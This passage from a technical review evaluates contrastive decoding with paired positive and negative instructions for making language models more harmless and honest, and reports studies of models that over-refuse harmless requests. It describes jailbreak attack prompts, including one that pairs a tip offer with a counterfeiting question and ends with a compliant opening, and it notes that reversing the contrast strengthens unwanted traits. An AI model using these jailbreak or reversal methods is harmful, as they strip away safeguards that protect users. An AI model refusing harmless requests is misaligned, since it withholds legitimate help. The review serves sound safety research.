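The method allows a separate negative instruction for each trait, but on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, Fu and colleagues used one for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together. It asks for minimal answers, encouragement to commit crimes, and a monotone voice. This simplifies their formula. With weights a and b for two traits, and a single P-,

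a × (P+ for trait 1)/P- + b × (P+ for trait 2)/P- = (a × P+ for trait 1 + b × P+ for trait 2)/P-

The user's weights then mix only the positive predictions, and every setting subtracts the same negative prediction. Subtracting it steers the model away from short answers even when the user asks only for harmlessness, although a short answer is often the safest response to a dangerous question.

Fu and colleagues ran two ablations on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to test what the instruction pairs contribute. In one, they replaced the constructed instructions with a single line that described the assistant's answers using one keyword for the desired trait. This version produced worse trade-offs between the traits than the full instructions, so the detail in the instructions helps.

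The other ablation removed the negative instruction and combined only the positive predictions. It did worse at every balance of the traits, which is evidence that the contrast helps. However, Fu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so if they removed the plausibility filter along with the contrast, some of the drop in performance may come from unlikely tokens that the filter would have blocked.

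### Training the pair

In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the two instructions as soft prompts instead of writing them. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that training adjusts directly, so it doesn't have to correspond to any words. The method appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026 as *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

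One soft prompt starts as the main part of the Llama 2 system prompt, and the other starts as an opposite text that permits harmful content and tells the model to follow any instruction. For training data, ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 without safety training answered each one under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, which gave 600 replies. ChatGPT labelled each reply as a refusal or an acceptance.

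Training the safe prompt makes refusals of harmful requests more likely and acceptances less likely. The loss for each token is −log P in a refusal and −log(1 − P) in an acceptance, where P is the probability the model gives that token. Training the adversarial prompt swaps the two losses. Both prompts are also trained on replies to harmless requests, which is meant to prevent over-refusal.

Training the soft prompt takes less than three minutes per model on a single GPU and doesn't change the model's weights. But it requires labelled examples, access to the model's internals and a new run for every model, so it loses some of the convenience of instruction contrast. Users also can't enter a soft prompt through an ordinary chat window.

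Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests, with greedy decoding and a gamma of 0.5, and ChatGPT judged the replies. On average, 71.4% were harmless under the manual safe prompt alone. Contrasting that prompt with a manual opposite raised the figure to 84.4%, and contrasting it with no prompt raised it to 85.4%. The trained pair reached 92.4%. Contrasting the safe prompt with no prompt therefore achieved two-thirds of the trained pair's 21-point gain without any negative instruction. The pattern was similar on CValues, but this test used written replies.

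The gain was largest in models with little safety training. Bloom-7B rose from 41.6% to 75.6%, while Vicuna-13B rose from 92.2% to 97.2%, the same score as with the manual opposite. The trained pair also helped Mistral-7B resist two jailbreaks, raising its share of harmless replies from 21% to 75% for one and from 44% to 96% for the other. On 100 general instructions, two of three models kept their quality, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%.

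To find out which half of the pair mattered, Zhao and colleagues mixed trained and manual prompts. The table gives the share of harmless replies from the Llama 2 model without safety training on three of the test sets:

| Positive | Negative | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual safe | No contrast | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Manual safe | No prompt | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
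| Manual safe | Manual opposite | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Manual safe | Trained | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Trained safe | No prompt | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Trained safe | Manual opposite | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Trained safe | Trained | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| No prompt | Trained | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The last row best shows what the contrast can do by itself. Without a positive instruction, subtracting even a prediction trained specifically to be harmful leaves more than four in five replies harmful. A model without safety training rarely gives refusal much probability unless it is prompted to refuse, so the positive instruction has to make refusal likely enough for the contrast to promote it.

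The pairs that mix a trained prompt with a manual one are harder to interpret. On AdvBench, the trained safe prompt contributes more than the trained negative prompt. On HarmfulQA, the fully manual pair scores 0.94, almost as much as the fully trained pair, and both mixed pairs do worse. Prompts that work well in one pair therefore don't necessarily work well in another. The trained safe prompt also produced safer replies than the manual one without a contrast, so part of the trained pair's advantage comes from its better positive instruction.

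### How strong should the contrast be?

Zhong and colleagues varied gamma from −0.5 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2, using Alpaca-7B on CValues. A negative gamma adds the harmful prediction instead of subtracting it. Accuracy rose steadily from −0.5 to 0.7, which is good evidence that the contrast shifts the output in a consistent direction and doesn't just disturb it. At 1.1, accuracy was lower than at 0.7. They report that 0.5 works best for written replies, but the sweep they present covers only multiple choice, where 0.7 was best.

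Bi and colleagues tried three values for each of their traits on Llama-2-7B:

| Trait and measure | gamma 0.2 | gamma 0.5 | gamma 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: answers that match the supplied text | 77.3 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
| Honesty: average TruthfulQA score | 39.6 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| Harmlessness: safe replies across attack types | 83.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

The middle value, 0.5, scores best each time. The honesty score drops most with a weak contrast, and the helpfulness score drops most with a strong one. At 0.8, helpfulness falls below the 76.8 that the same model averaged with a good prompt and no contrast. With only three values tested, the true optimum could be well above or below 0.5.

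Dong and colleagues found that the best strength depends on how far the desired behaviour is from what the model usually does. All five models followed IFEval's format rules best at w = 1, and four of them did worse at w = 2 than with no contrast. Most models kept getting better at playing a weak student up to w = 2, but the stronger contrast also hurt models asked to play a good student. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 83.5% to 65.5%. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a w between 0.5 and 1, equivalent to a gamma between 0.33 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues recommend a gamma of 0.4 or 0.5.

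Most of this tuning used test data. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.7 using the same CValues questions they report results on. Bi and colleagues' figures for 0.5 exactly match the averages of their main test results, so their sweep used the test questions too. Zhao and colleagues varied the strength on three of their five test sets. Dong and colleagues highlight the strength that scored best on the test for each model and task.

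The resulting bias probably matters little where the gains are large. Tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting, and Bi and colleagues used 0.5 for every trait and all four of their models. The bias matters more when differences are small. Zhong and colleagues tuned gamma using their default negative instruction, the rewritten opposite, but the other negative instructions might do best at different strengths. This could partly explain why the rewritten opposite beat random words by 0.8 points on CValues.

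## Does the contrast make a model more harmless?

Instruction contrast makes replies to harmful requests safer on almost every model its developers tested. When their tests separate the effect of the contrast from that of the positive instruction, the gain ranges from almost nothing to about 14 points. Much larger gains appeared in 2026, but they also include the effect of the positive instruction.

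### Harmful questions asked directly

Zhong and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Six of them (two sizes each of Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca) were trained to follow instructions through SFT alone. The other four (two sizes each of InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat) had also gone through RLHF. The baseline was greedy decoding with the positive instruction alone, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the contrast.

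Two of the six safety benchmarks, CValues and SafetyBench, are multiple choice. In the other four, the model writes a reply. DangerousQA has 200 harmful questions, HarmfulQA has 1,960 across ten topics, and Do-Not-Answer has 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. XSTest combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that look similar.

The gains were largest on the written tests. On Alpaca-13B, the share of safe replies rose from 71.5% to 85.0% on DangerousQA and from 60.3% to 74.3% on HarmfulQA. The score on XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 74.5% to 85.5%. The HarmfulQA gain is about 270 more safe replies, far too many to be due to chance, but about a quarter of the replies on that test were still harmful.

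ChatGPT judged the replies. To check its judgments, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the Alpaca models' DangerousQA replies with and without the contrast, and had people do the same for Alpaca-7B. Both gave results close to ChatGPT's. The human check covers only one small model and 200 questions, but it suggests the gain is unlikely to be an artefact of using ChatGPT as the judge.

Only the Alpaca and Vicuna models took the full set of written tests, so the evidence on RLHF models comes mostly from multiple choice. These are the CValues results for 7-billion-parameter models, in order of their score without the contrast:

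| Model | Training after pre-training | Positive instruction alone | With contrast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | none | 56.48% | 63.03% | 6.55 |
| Vicuna | SFT | 64.89% | 67.82% | 2.93 |
| Alpaca | SFT | 68.81% | 72.49% | 3.68 |
| Llama 2 chat | SFT and RLHF | 75.82% | 79.56% | 3.74 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | SFT | 80.37% | 84.22% | 3.85 |
| InternLM-chat | SFT and RLHF | 85.28% | 85.92% | 0.64 |
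| Qwen-chat | SFT and RLHF | 89.19% | 89.25% | 0.06 |

Qwen-chat's gain is a single question out of 1,712. A high starting score explains the small gains better than RLHF does, since the two models that barely improved were already above 85%, while Llama 2 chat, which also had RLHF, gained as much as Alpaca. The SafetyBench results fit this explanation. In Chinese, InternLM-chat-7B started at 73.3% and gained 3.7 points, while Qwen-chat-14B started at 82.8% and gained 0.4. The average gain on SafetyBench across all models was only about one point.

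Models that handle direct questions well can still fail when someone attacks them. Zhong and colleagues put a known jailbreak in front of each question from DangerousQA and Do-Not-Answer and gave the combined prompts to Llama 2 chat and another safety-trained model. ChatGPT preferred the replies written with the contrast. But it was instructed to judge such comparisons by how effectively each reply refused, so a model that refused everything would have done very well.

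They also tried subtracting the predictions of a much smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, from Alpaca-7B's, as in the original contrastive decoding. This did worse than instruction contrast on all three benchmarks they used for the comparison. A weaker model is apparently a poorer source of harmful predictions than Alpaca-7B itself when given a harmful instruction.

### Attack prompts

Bi and colleagues tested harmlessness on SafeEdit, a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each of nine categories, such as illegal activities, bias and privacy breaches. Wang and colleagues combined these questions with 48 attack prompts that they collected from websites and papers or wrote themselves. One combined prompt contains a promise of a ten-dollar tip and a question about how to counterfeit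 money, and ends with the first words of a compliant answer. The test set has 1,350 items.

A classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on human-labelled replies marks each reply as safe or unsafe. It is about 97% accurate. Defence success is the share of attack prompts that receive a safe reply.

SafeEdit also has four "defence generalisation" scores. Wang and colleagues designed them for methods that edit a model's weights using one attack and then need testing on others. Instruction contrast doesn't edit anything, so here the scores simply cover more prompts: the bare question, the same question with another attack, another question with the same attack, and a new combination of both. The table gives Bi and colleagues' results for the unmodified model and then for the contrast at a gamma of 0.5:

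| Model | Defence success | Safe replies to the bare question | Safe replies to another attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.59% → 96.67% | 76.96% → 98.67% | 22.41% → 82.30% | 7.01 → 7.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.15% → 95.26% | 54.81% → 92.96% | 18.07% → 84.81% | 7.46 → 5.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.85% → 38.67% | 34.44% → 86.67% | 9.04% → 36.44% | 7.66 → 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.63% → 76.00% | 72.59% → 88.89% | 7.11% → 76.89% | 8.01 → 6.44 |

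These improvements are very large, but Mistral-7B still gave unsafe replies to three in five attacks, even though it became much safer on bare questions. The plausibility filter could be responsible, since it blocks refusals whenever an attack makes the model almost certain to comply, but the published experiments don't test this.

Fluency fell in three of the four models, most in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, although Bi and colleagues describe it as preserved. The score measures how varied the short word sequences in a reply are, so it drops when text repeats itself. It also tends to be lower for short replies, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models wrote worse text or switched from long harmful answers to brief refusals.

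### How much of this is the contrast?

On SafeEdit, Bi and colleagues compare the contrast with the unmodified model and with fine-tuned and edited versions of it, but not with the same model given only the positive instruction and decoded normally. They did include prompt-only baselines for context-faithfulness. Without one for harmlessness, the results don't show how much of Llama-3-8B's 83-point rise in defence success came from the contrast and how much came from telling the model to be safe.

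In their test of different contrast strengths on Llama-2-7B, a gamma of 0.2 raised the average generalisation score by 86% as much as a gamma of 0.5 did, as one would expect if the positive instruction caused most of the rise. But a small gamma can be enough to flip a close decision between "Sure" and "Sorry", so a weak contrast might also have a large effect. Running the model at a gamma of 0, which removes the contrast, would show how much of the rise comes from the positive instruction alone.

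The positive instruction accounted for most of Alpaca-7B's gain on DangerousQA, but the same may not hold on SafeEdit, where the model was different and the questions included attacks.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on SafeEdit. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by also measuring question answering and summarisation to find side effects. Bi and colleagues report only fluency, which SafeEdit measures on replies to malicious prompts. They don't test whether the safety contrast makes models refuse harmless requests.

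The contrast likely makes a model refuse some harmless requests. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. Under the positive instruction, the word "kill" slightly raises the chance of a refusal, while the negative instruction tells the model to obey every command. With invented numbers, "Sure" might have a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 30% under the positive instruction, against 90% and 1% under the negative one. With the positive instruction alone, greedy decoding picks "Sure" and the model answers the question. With the contrast, "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" at a gamma of about 0.15, well below the usual 0.5. Because the calculation is the same as for a dangerous request, the subtraction amplifies mistaken caution as well as justified caution.

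XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to detect over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Zhong and colleagues list these prompts among their test data and wrote instructions for ChatGPT to classify replies as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. However, they report results only for the 200 unsafe prompts, so their experiments don't show how the contrast affects over-refusal. Alpaca-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general user instructions, rose from 37.3% to 43.2% with the contrast. This is evidence against a broad loss of usefulness, but AlpacaEval wasn't built to test for over-refusal.

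### Subtracting the safety prompt

A contrast between prompts can also reduce over-refusal. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) first studied why models refuse questions such as the one about Python. They had Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B label sentences as safe or unsafe and measured how much each word influenced the label. A word like "kill" had about the same influence in a harmless sentence as in a harmful one, and a system prompt that stressed safety increased that influence.

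Their method, Self-CD, runs the model once with the safety prompt and once with no system prompt. It treats the difference between the two predictions as a measure of excessive caution and subtracts a multiple of it:

score = logit with safety prompt − α × (logit with safety prompt − logit with no prompt)

At their recommended α of 2.5, this works out as

score = 2.5 × logit with no prompt − 1.5 × logit with safety prompt

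This is the guidance form with w = 1.5, or a gamma of 0.6. It uses no prompt in place of the positive instruction and the safety prompt as the negative one. For most of their models, the safety prompt is the Llama 2 system prompt, which Zhong and colleagues use as their positive instruction. More generally, reversing the sign of a contrast strengthens the unwanted trait, so the method does not protect against someone who controls the decoding.

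At an α of 1, the safety prompt cancels out, leaving only the model's prediction without it. Shi and colleagues' results confirm this, since all four models they tested at different strengths refused at the same rate at an α of 1 as with no system prompt. Isolating the effect of the contrast therefore requires comparing Self-CD with the model without a system prompt, not with the model under the safety prompt.

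They tested eight models on XSTest's safe prompts and on OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions that contain alarming words. GPT-4 wrote the OKTest questions and the researchers checked them by hand. GPT-4 also judged whether each reply was a refusal, and its judgements were close to those of three people on a sample of models. The averages below come from the per-model refusal rates and differ slightly from the printed averages:

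| Harmless questions | Safety prompt | No system prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 37.2% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| OKTest | 28.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |

The contrast accounts for half of the improvement on XSTest but only about a third on OKTest, and removing the safety prompt accounts for the rest. The OKTest result is probably the better guide, because the researchers chose α using XSTest's safe prompts. The split also varies greatly between models. On XSTest, Mistral-7B fell from 44.8% to 4.4% when the safety prompt was removed, so the contrast could add very little. Llama-2-7B fell from 54.4% to 38.0% without the safety prompt, and then to 10.0% with the contrast.

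An ordinary prompt didn't work as well as the subtraction. Telling the models to put helpfulness first gave average refusal rates of 20.1% and 12.6%, little better than using no system prompt.

Shi and colleagues tested whether Self-CD made models less safe by comparing four models' replies with and without it on XSTest's unsafe prompts and a set of hateful prompts. The replies were about equally safe either way. Later tests on newer models were less favourable to Self-CD.

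### Newer models

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, tested Self-CD again on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Their baseline had no system prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of the contrast. They also built their own method, AdaCD, which uses a different pair of prompts. It compares the model's prediction under the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" with its prediction under no system prompt, and uses the difference to find the tokens that lead to refusal.

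AdaCD then decides at each step whether to add or subtract this difference. If the refusing version's top token is also the top token without the instruction, and the model is about as confident in both cases, the method assumes that refusal is justified and strengthens it. Otherwise it weakens it. The table averages the three models' refusal rates, over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of malicious ones:

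| Method | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, no contrast | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| AdaCD, always subtracting | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD, always adding | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| AdaCD, switching | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Self-CD reduced over-refusal by eight points, but it also reduced refusals of malicious requests by six. On one malicious test set, Llama-3-8B's refusals dropped from 99% to 85%. GPT-4's average rating of the replies' general usefulness also fell, from 4.43 to 3.88, with the largest losses in helpfulness and depth. These results come from Qi and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method but used the settings that Self-CD's developers recommend.

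The row for always adding is the closest these tests come to a safety contrast. Refusals of harmless requests rose by more than 18 points, while refusals of malicious ones had almost no room to rise. This case is extreme, though, because the method starts from the prediction under an instruction to refuse. The table also doesn't show what that instruction would do without the contrast. A milder pair of instructions might cause much less over-refusal.

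Switching avoids most of this trade-off. Qi and colleagues adjust only the first few tokens of a reply, which adds 2% to 5% to the generation time per token, while Self-CD roughly doubles it. The adjustment works even though it is brief, which fits the idea that a reply's opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

One of their examples also shows how much the plausibility filter matters. When someone asks Qwen3-8B how to kill a character in the video game Call of Duty, its likeliest first token is "I", at 60.8%, and the reply becomes a refusal. "Kill" has a probability of 0.87% and "Sure" 0.41%. Subtracting the refusal difference raises "Kill" to about 90%. The common filter threshold of 0.1 would exclude both tokens, because it would require a probability of at least 6.1% here. Qi and colleagues use 0.01, which keeps "Kill" eligible.

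The baseline's 99.5% refusal rate suggests that a safety contrast can add little when newer models face openly malicious requests. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3 is already close to the maximum safety score in several attack scenarios, where further changes to decoding add little. But safety scores depend heavily on the test. Llama-3-8B refused about 99% of malicious requests in Qi and colleagues' experiments, yet it gave safe replies to only 55% of SafeEdit's bare questions. Differences in the questions, judges and definitions of a safe reply could all contribute to that gap.

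A safety contrast can also suppress behaviour that the operator wants. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) examines fine-tuning models to play fictional characters, which can weaken their safety. In its tests, the method of Zhong and colleagues kept safety close to the original model's level, and closer than any other method did. But it improved role-play only about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

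Other ways of intervening during generation may strike a better balance between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the size of the updates that one of the model's layers makes to its internal representation, with no contrasting prompt. On each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, their method blocked more jailbreaks on average and refused fewer harmless requests than any of seven other defences, some of which change decoding.

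## Does it make a model more honest?

Instruction contrast makes models prefer true answers to false ones more often, by 2 to 17 percentage points in Bi and colleagues' tests of four models. Honesty is slightly different, because it depends on whether a model asserts what it takes to be true, and the tests of this method provide little evidence about that.

### Three things called honesty

Researchers who test this method use "honesty" to mean either truthfulness, which is how often a model answers questions correctly, or factual precision, which is the share of claims in a long text that are correct. Neither measures honesty in the everyday sense of asserting only what one believes, because a sincere model will repeat a false date it has learned, and an insincere one can be correct by accident.

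The contrast can't add facts the model lacks, because both predictions come from the same weights. It can make answers more truthful only if the model has learned something about which answer is right and the negative instruction makes the wrong one more likely. Lv, Feng and Xie (2024), in *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality*, asked a model what happens if you walk under a ladder. It answered that you will have bad luck when given the positive instruction alone, but that nothing happens when the contrast was used. The training data presumably contained both the superstition and its debunking, and the instruction to give wrong answers made the superstition more likely.

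Contrasting the two instructions changes little when the model never learned the fact, such as an obscure birth date. The model has no right answer to avoid when instructed to answer wrongly, so it gives each candidate date about the same probability under both instructions.

If the model has learned something false, the contrast can make its answers less accurate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that under the positive instruction a false answer has a probability of 50% and the true one 30%. An instruction to lie makes the model less likely to give the answer it has learned, so the false answer drops to 10% and the true one rises to 40%. At a gamma of 0.5, the contrast makes the false answer 3.3 times as likely as the true one, up from 1.7 times under the positive instruction alone.

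Subtracting the predictions a model makes when instructed to lie pushes it towards what it represents as true, even if that is false. In principle, the method is therefore better suited to making a model sincere than to making it truthful.

### How TruthfulQA and FActScore work

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with a best answer, other true answers and several false ones. In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't pick a letter. A program computes how likely the model is to write each listed answer after the question, and derives three scores from these probabilities:

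- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer is more likely than every false one.
- MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for all the listed answers, averaged over the questions.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that are more likely than every false one, also averaged over the questions.

Suppose the ladder question has two true answers with relative probabilities of 20 and 5, and two false ones at 10 and 5. The best answer, at 20, is more likely than either false one, so the question counts towards MC1. MC2 is 25/40, or 62.5%. MC3 is 50%, because only one of the two true answers is more likely than both false ones.

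MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the answers, but MC2 also depends on how far apart their probabilities are. Plain subtraction at a gamma of 0.5 flattens the probabilities much as a temperature of 2 does, which can change MC2 even if the order stays the same. In this example, taking the square root of each number lowers MC2 to 55%. The same flattening would raise MC2 for a model that strongly favours false answers.

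For FActScore, the model writes biographies. Another language model splits each one into atomic facts, such as a birth year or an occupation, and checks them against a reference source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. A model can raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims or by declining to write about obscure people, so how many facts it gives and how often it replies matter too.

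### Results on four models

Bi and colleagues compared the contrast, at a gamma of 0.5, with DoLa, the layer-based contrast, and two other methods. SLED adjusts the logits according to how they change from layer to layer, and RECITE prompts the model to recite what it remembers about a subject before answering. These are the MC1 scores:

| Model | Unmodified | SLED | RECITE | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
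| Llama-2-7B | 33.66% | 37.08% | 32.19% | 42.59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.95% | 41.37% | 41.98% | 49.21% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.59% | 45.41% | 49.79% | 50.79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.88% | 44.92% | 47.24% | 54.95% |

DoLa improved MC1 only for Llama-3-8B, raising it to 39.16%. The contrast had the highest MC1 scores on all four models, but on Mistral-7B it beat RECITE by only about eight questions. It also had the highest MC2 scores, though always by less than a point.

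The table has no row for the same model with the honesty instruction and ordinary decoding, so it doesn't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the positive instruction. The test of different contrast strengths is a rough substitute. Averaged over MC1, MC2 and MC3, Llama-2-7B scores 36.6 unmodified, 39.6 at a gamma of 0.2 and 46.8 at 0.5. If the positive instruction caused most of the gain, most of it should already appear at 0.2, but less than a third does. On harmlessness, the weak contrast achieved 86% of the stronger one's gain. The contrast therefore seems to matter more for TruthfulQA than for SafeEdit, although flattening may account for some of the rise in MC2.

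The gains on FActScore are smaller for every model except Mistral-7B:

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa | SLED | Contrast | Facts per biography, unmodified → contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2% | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% | 25.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.2% | 41.8% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 20.8 → 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5% | 46.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 22.5 → 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 26.9 → 29.0 |

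The contrast raised the score but also made the biographies longer, so they contained more errors. Llama-3-8B's biographies went from about 7 supported facts and 14 unsupported ones to about 28 supported and 35 unsupported. Llama-2-7B's unsupported facts rose from about 17 to 29.

### Testing each instruction alone

Lv and colleagues ran the comparison that Bi and colleagues left out. They used LLaMA-7B, an older model not trained to follow instructions. Their positive instruction tells the model to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. The negative instruction describes "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence" that gives wrong answers even when it secretly knows the right one. They used a gamma of 0.5 and a plausibility filter.

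| Setting | MC1 | MC2 | Written answers: true | Written answers: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 19.0% | 33.7% | 26.6% | 25.9% |
| Negative alone | 18.6% | 33.1% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Positive alone | 25.5% | 44.1% | 33.9% | 30.6% |
| Contrast | 30.2% | 53.6% | 38.9% | 32.4% |

The positive instruction accounts for 6.5 points of the 11-point gain on MC1, and the contrast for 4.7. For written answers, the contrast increases the share that are true by 5 points, but the share that are both true and informative by only 1.8 points, or about 15 questions. Most of the remaining increase comes from replies like "I have no comment", which count as true because they assert nothing false. One of the researchers judged the written answers, and a difference of 15 questions could depend on how they judged a few borderline answers.

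On multiple choice, the negative instruction barely lowered the score when used alone. For written answers, the prompt also included examples of wrong replies, and the share of true answers fell by almost half. Without examples, LLaMA-7B may not have followed the instruction to lie. If so, the multiple-choice contrast was close to subtracting the prediction made with no instruction, which mostly amplifies the positive instruction's effect. The experiments didn't include subtracting that prediction directly, which would test this explanation. The wording of the negative instruction made little difference. Lv and colleagues got an MC1 score of 30.0% with a one-line instruction to give incorrect answers and 30.2% with the elaborate liar instruction.

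With the larger LLaMA-13B, the contrast raised MC1 from 27.1% under the positive instruction to 29.4%, and MC2 from 45.5% to 54.2%. Flattening could partly explain why MC2 rose more.

### Prompting a model to hallucinate, or training it to

In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to produce the errors that contrastive decoding subtracts. Their main method fine-tunes a copy of the model on false statements, which ChatGPT writes by altering true ones, such as by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore. They also tried replacing the fine-tuning with a system prompt that tells the model to fabricate information.

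All the rows below use Llama-2-7B-chat as the main model. There is no honesty instruction, so any gain comes from the contrast:

| Source of the subtracted prediction | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 37.62% | 54.60% | 28.12% |
| Same model, told to fabricate | 37.87% | 57.77% | 33.94% |
| Llama-2-7B before chat training | 41.79% | 60.44% | 34.38% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on false answers | 43.01% | 65.57% | 38.20% |
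| 7-billion-parameter model trained on false answers | 46.32% | 69.08% | 41.25% |

The instruction to fabricate raised MC1 by only two questions out of 817, but it raised MC3 by almost 6 points. The untrained base model was a better source of errors to subtract, even though it had not been told to lie.

This fits the harmlessness results, in which subtracting a trained harmful prediction did little without a positive instruction. Bi and colleagues gained 9 points on the same Llama 2 model with a pair of instructions. Their positive instruction may have caused some of the difference, but their fabrication prompt may also have been better. Comparing the final scores directly wouldn't show the cause, because the two groups' baselines differ by 4 points for nominally the same model.

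Training on false answers probably works better because it produces errors closer to the model's own. Zhang and colleagues tested this by collecting 294 answers from Llama-2-7B-chat that people had judged wrong. Training the negative copy on these gave an MC1 score of 39.22%, about the same as training on 1,000 invented errors (39.12%), and higher MC2 and MC3 scores. Real errors were therefore more effective per example, though training on 10,000 invented ones still gave much better results.

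Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that a weakened prediction may have lost ordinary language ability as well as accuracy, in which case subtracting it rewards fluency as well as truth. For models that describe images, *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports that amplifying the induced errors makes the contrast more effective, but describes its condition for success as necessary, not sufficient. A newer method, *DHI* (2026), trains the negative copy on factual data with a modified objective, so it needs no false examples or fabrication prompt.

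On FActScore, Zhang and colleagues' trained contrast raised Llama-2-7B-chat from 63.8% to 66.3%, with almost no change in the number of facts. DoLa lowered the score to 61.3%. GPT-4 compared 80 pairs of biographies and judged the version written with the contrast more factual in 32 cases and less factual in 17. FActScore results from different papers are hard to compare. Bi and colleagues' baseline for the same model was only 33.2%, but the two groups used different models as judges, and in Zhang and colleagues' test Llama-2-7B-chat wrote a biography for only 37.5% of the names.

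### What a TruthfulQA gain can show

In the multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones, whereas in the written test it has to produce a true answer itself. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) describes the usual way to grade written answers, in which GPT-4 compares each one with lists of typical correct and wrong answers, then judges separately whether it is informative. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the contrast gained 4.7 points on MC1 but only 1.8 points for written answers that were both true and informative. Bi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report only multiple-choice results for TruthfulQA.

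TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. Lv and colleagues print six questions whose answers the contrast corrected, and all six new answers deny something or decline to comment. One answer is that nothing happens if you walk into a wardrobe, and another is that there are no cats that aren't cats. A general tendency towards denial would produce the same improvements even if the model were no better at recognizing truth. Their positive instruction adds to this problem because its advice about myths and literal reading nearly describes what TruthfulQA rewards. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

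Another benchmark, FACTOR, gives some evidence against this explanation. It tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a factual statement than to three altered versions of it, so a model can't raise its score by denying things. For LLaMA-7B, the positive instruction alone had almost no effect on the score. The contrast raised it from 58.6% to 60.4% on Wikipedia text and from 58.3% to 62.4% on news. For LLaMA-13B, the score rose by 3 points on news but fell slightly on Wikipedia text. The contrast seems to help models recognise facts, but much less than the TruthfulQA scores suggest.

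It's also unclear how closely role-played falsehoods resemble real errors. Asked about the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov, Llama-2-7B-chat gave his birth year as 1904 instead of 1900. When Zhang and colleagues reversed their contrast to encourage hallucination, the model invented a Siberian childhood and the nickname "Professor". These inventions were more elaborate than the original error, which was small and plausible. Yet subtracting the trained prediction corrected the birth year, so the errors don't have to match exactly.

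A model instructed to lie can still give many true answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to judge whether simple factual statements were true, and told it to answer incorrectly. It still answered correctly 40% of the time. A model that could identify the true statements and followed the instruction consistently would score close to zero, while guessing would give 50%. Subtracting the predictions a model makes under such an instruction would remove some falsehoods, but it would also penalise many true answers.

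A deceiver chooses a falsehood because it serves a purpose, and tells the truth when a lie would gain nothing. An instruction to answer every question wrongly gives the model no such purpose, so steering the model away from the answers it produces under that instruction may not reduce the lies it tells to reach a goal.

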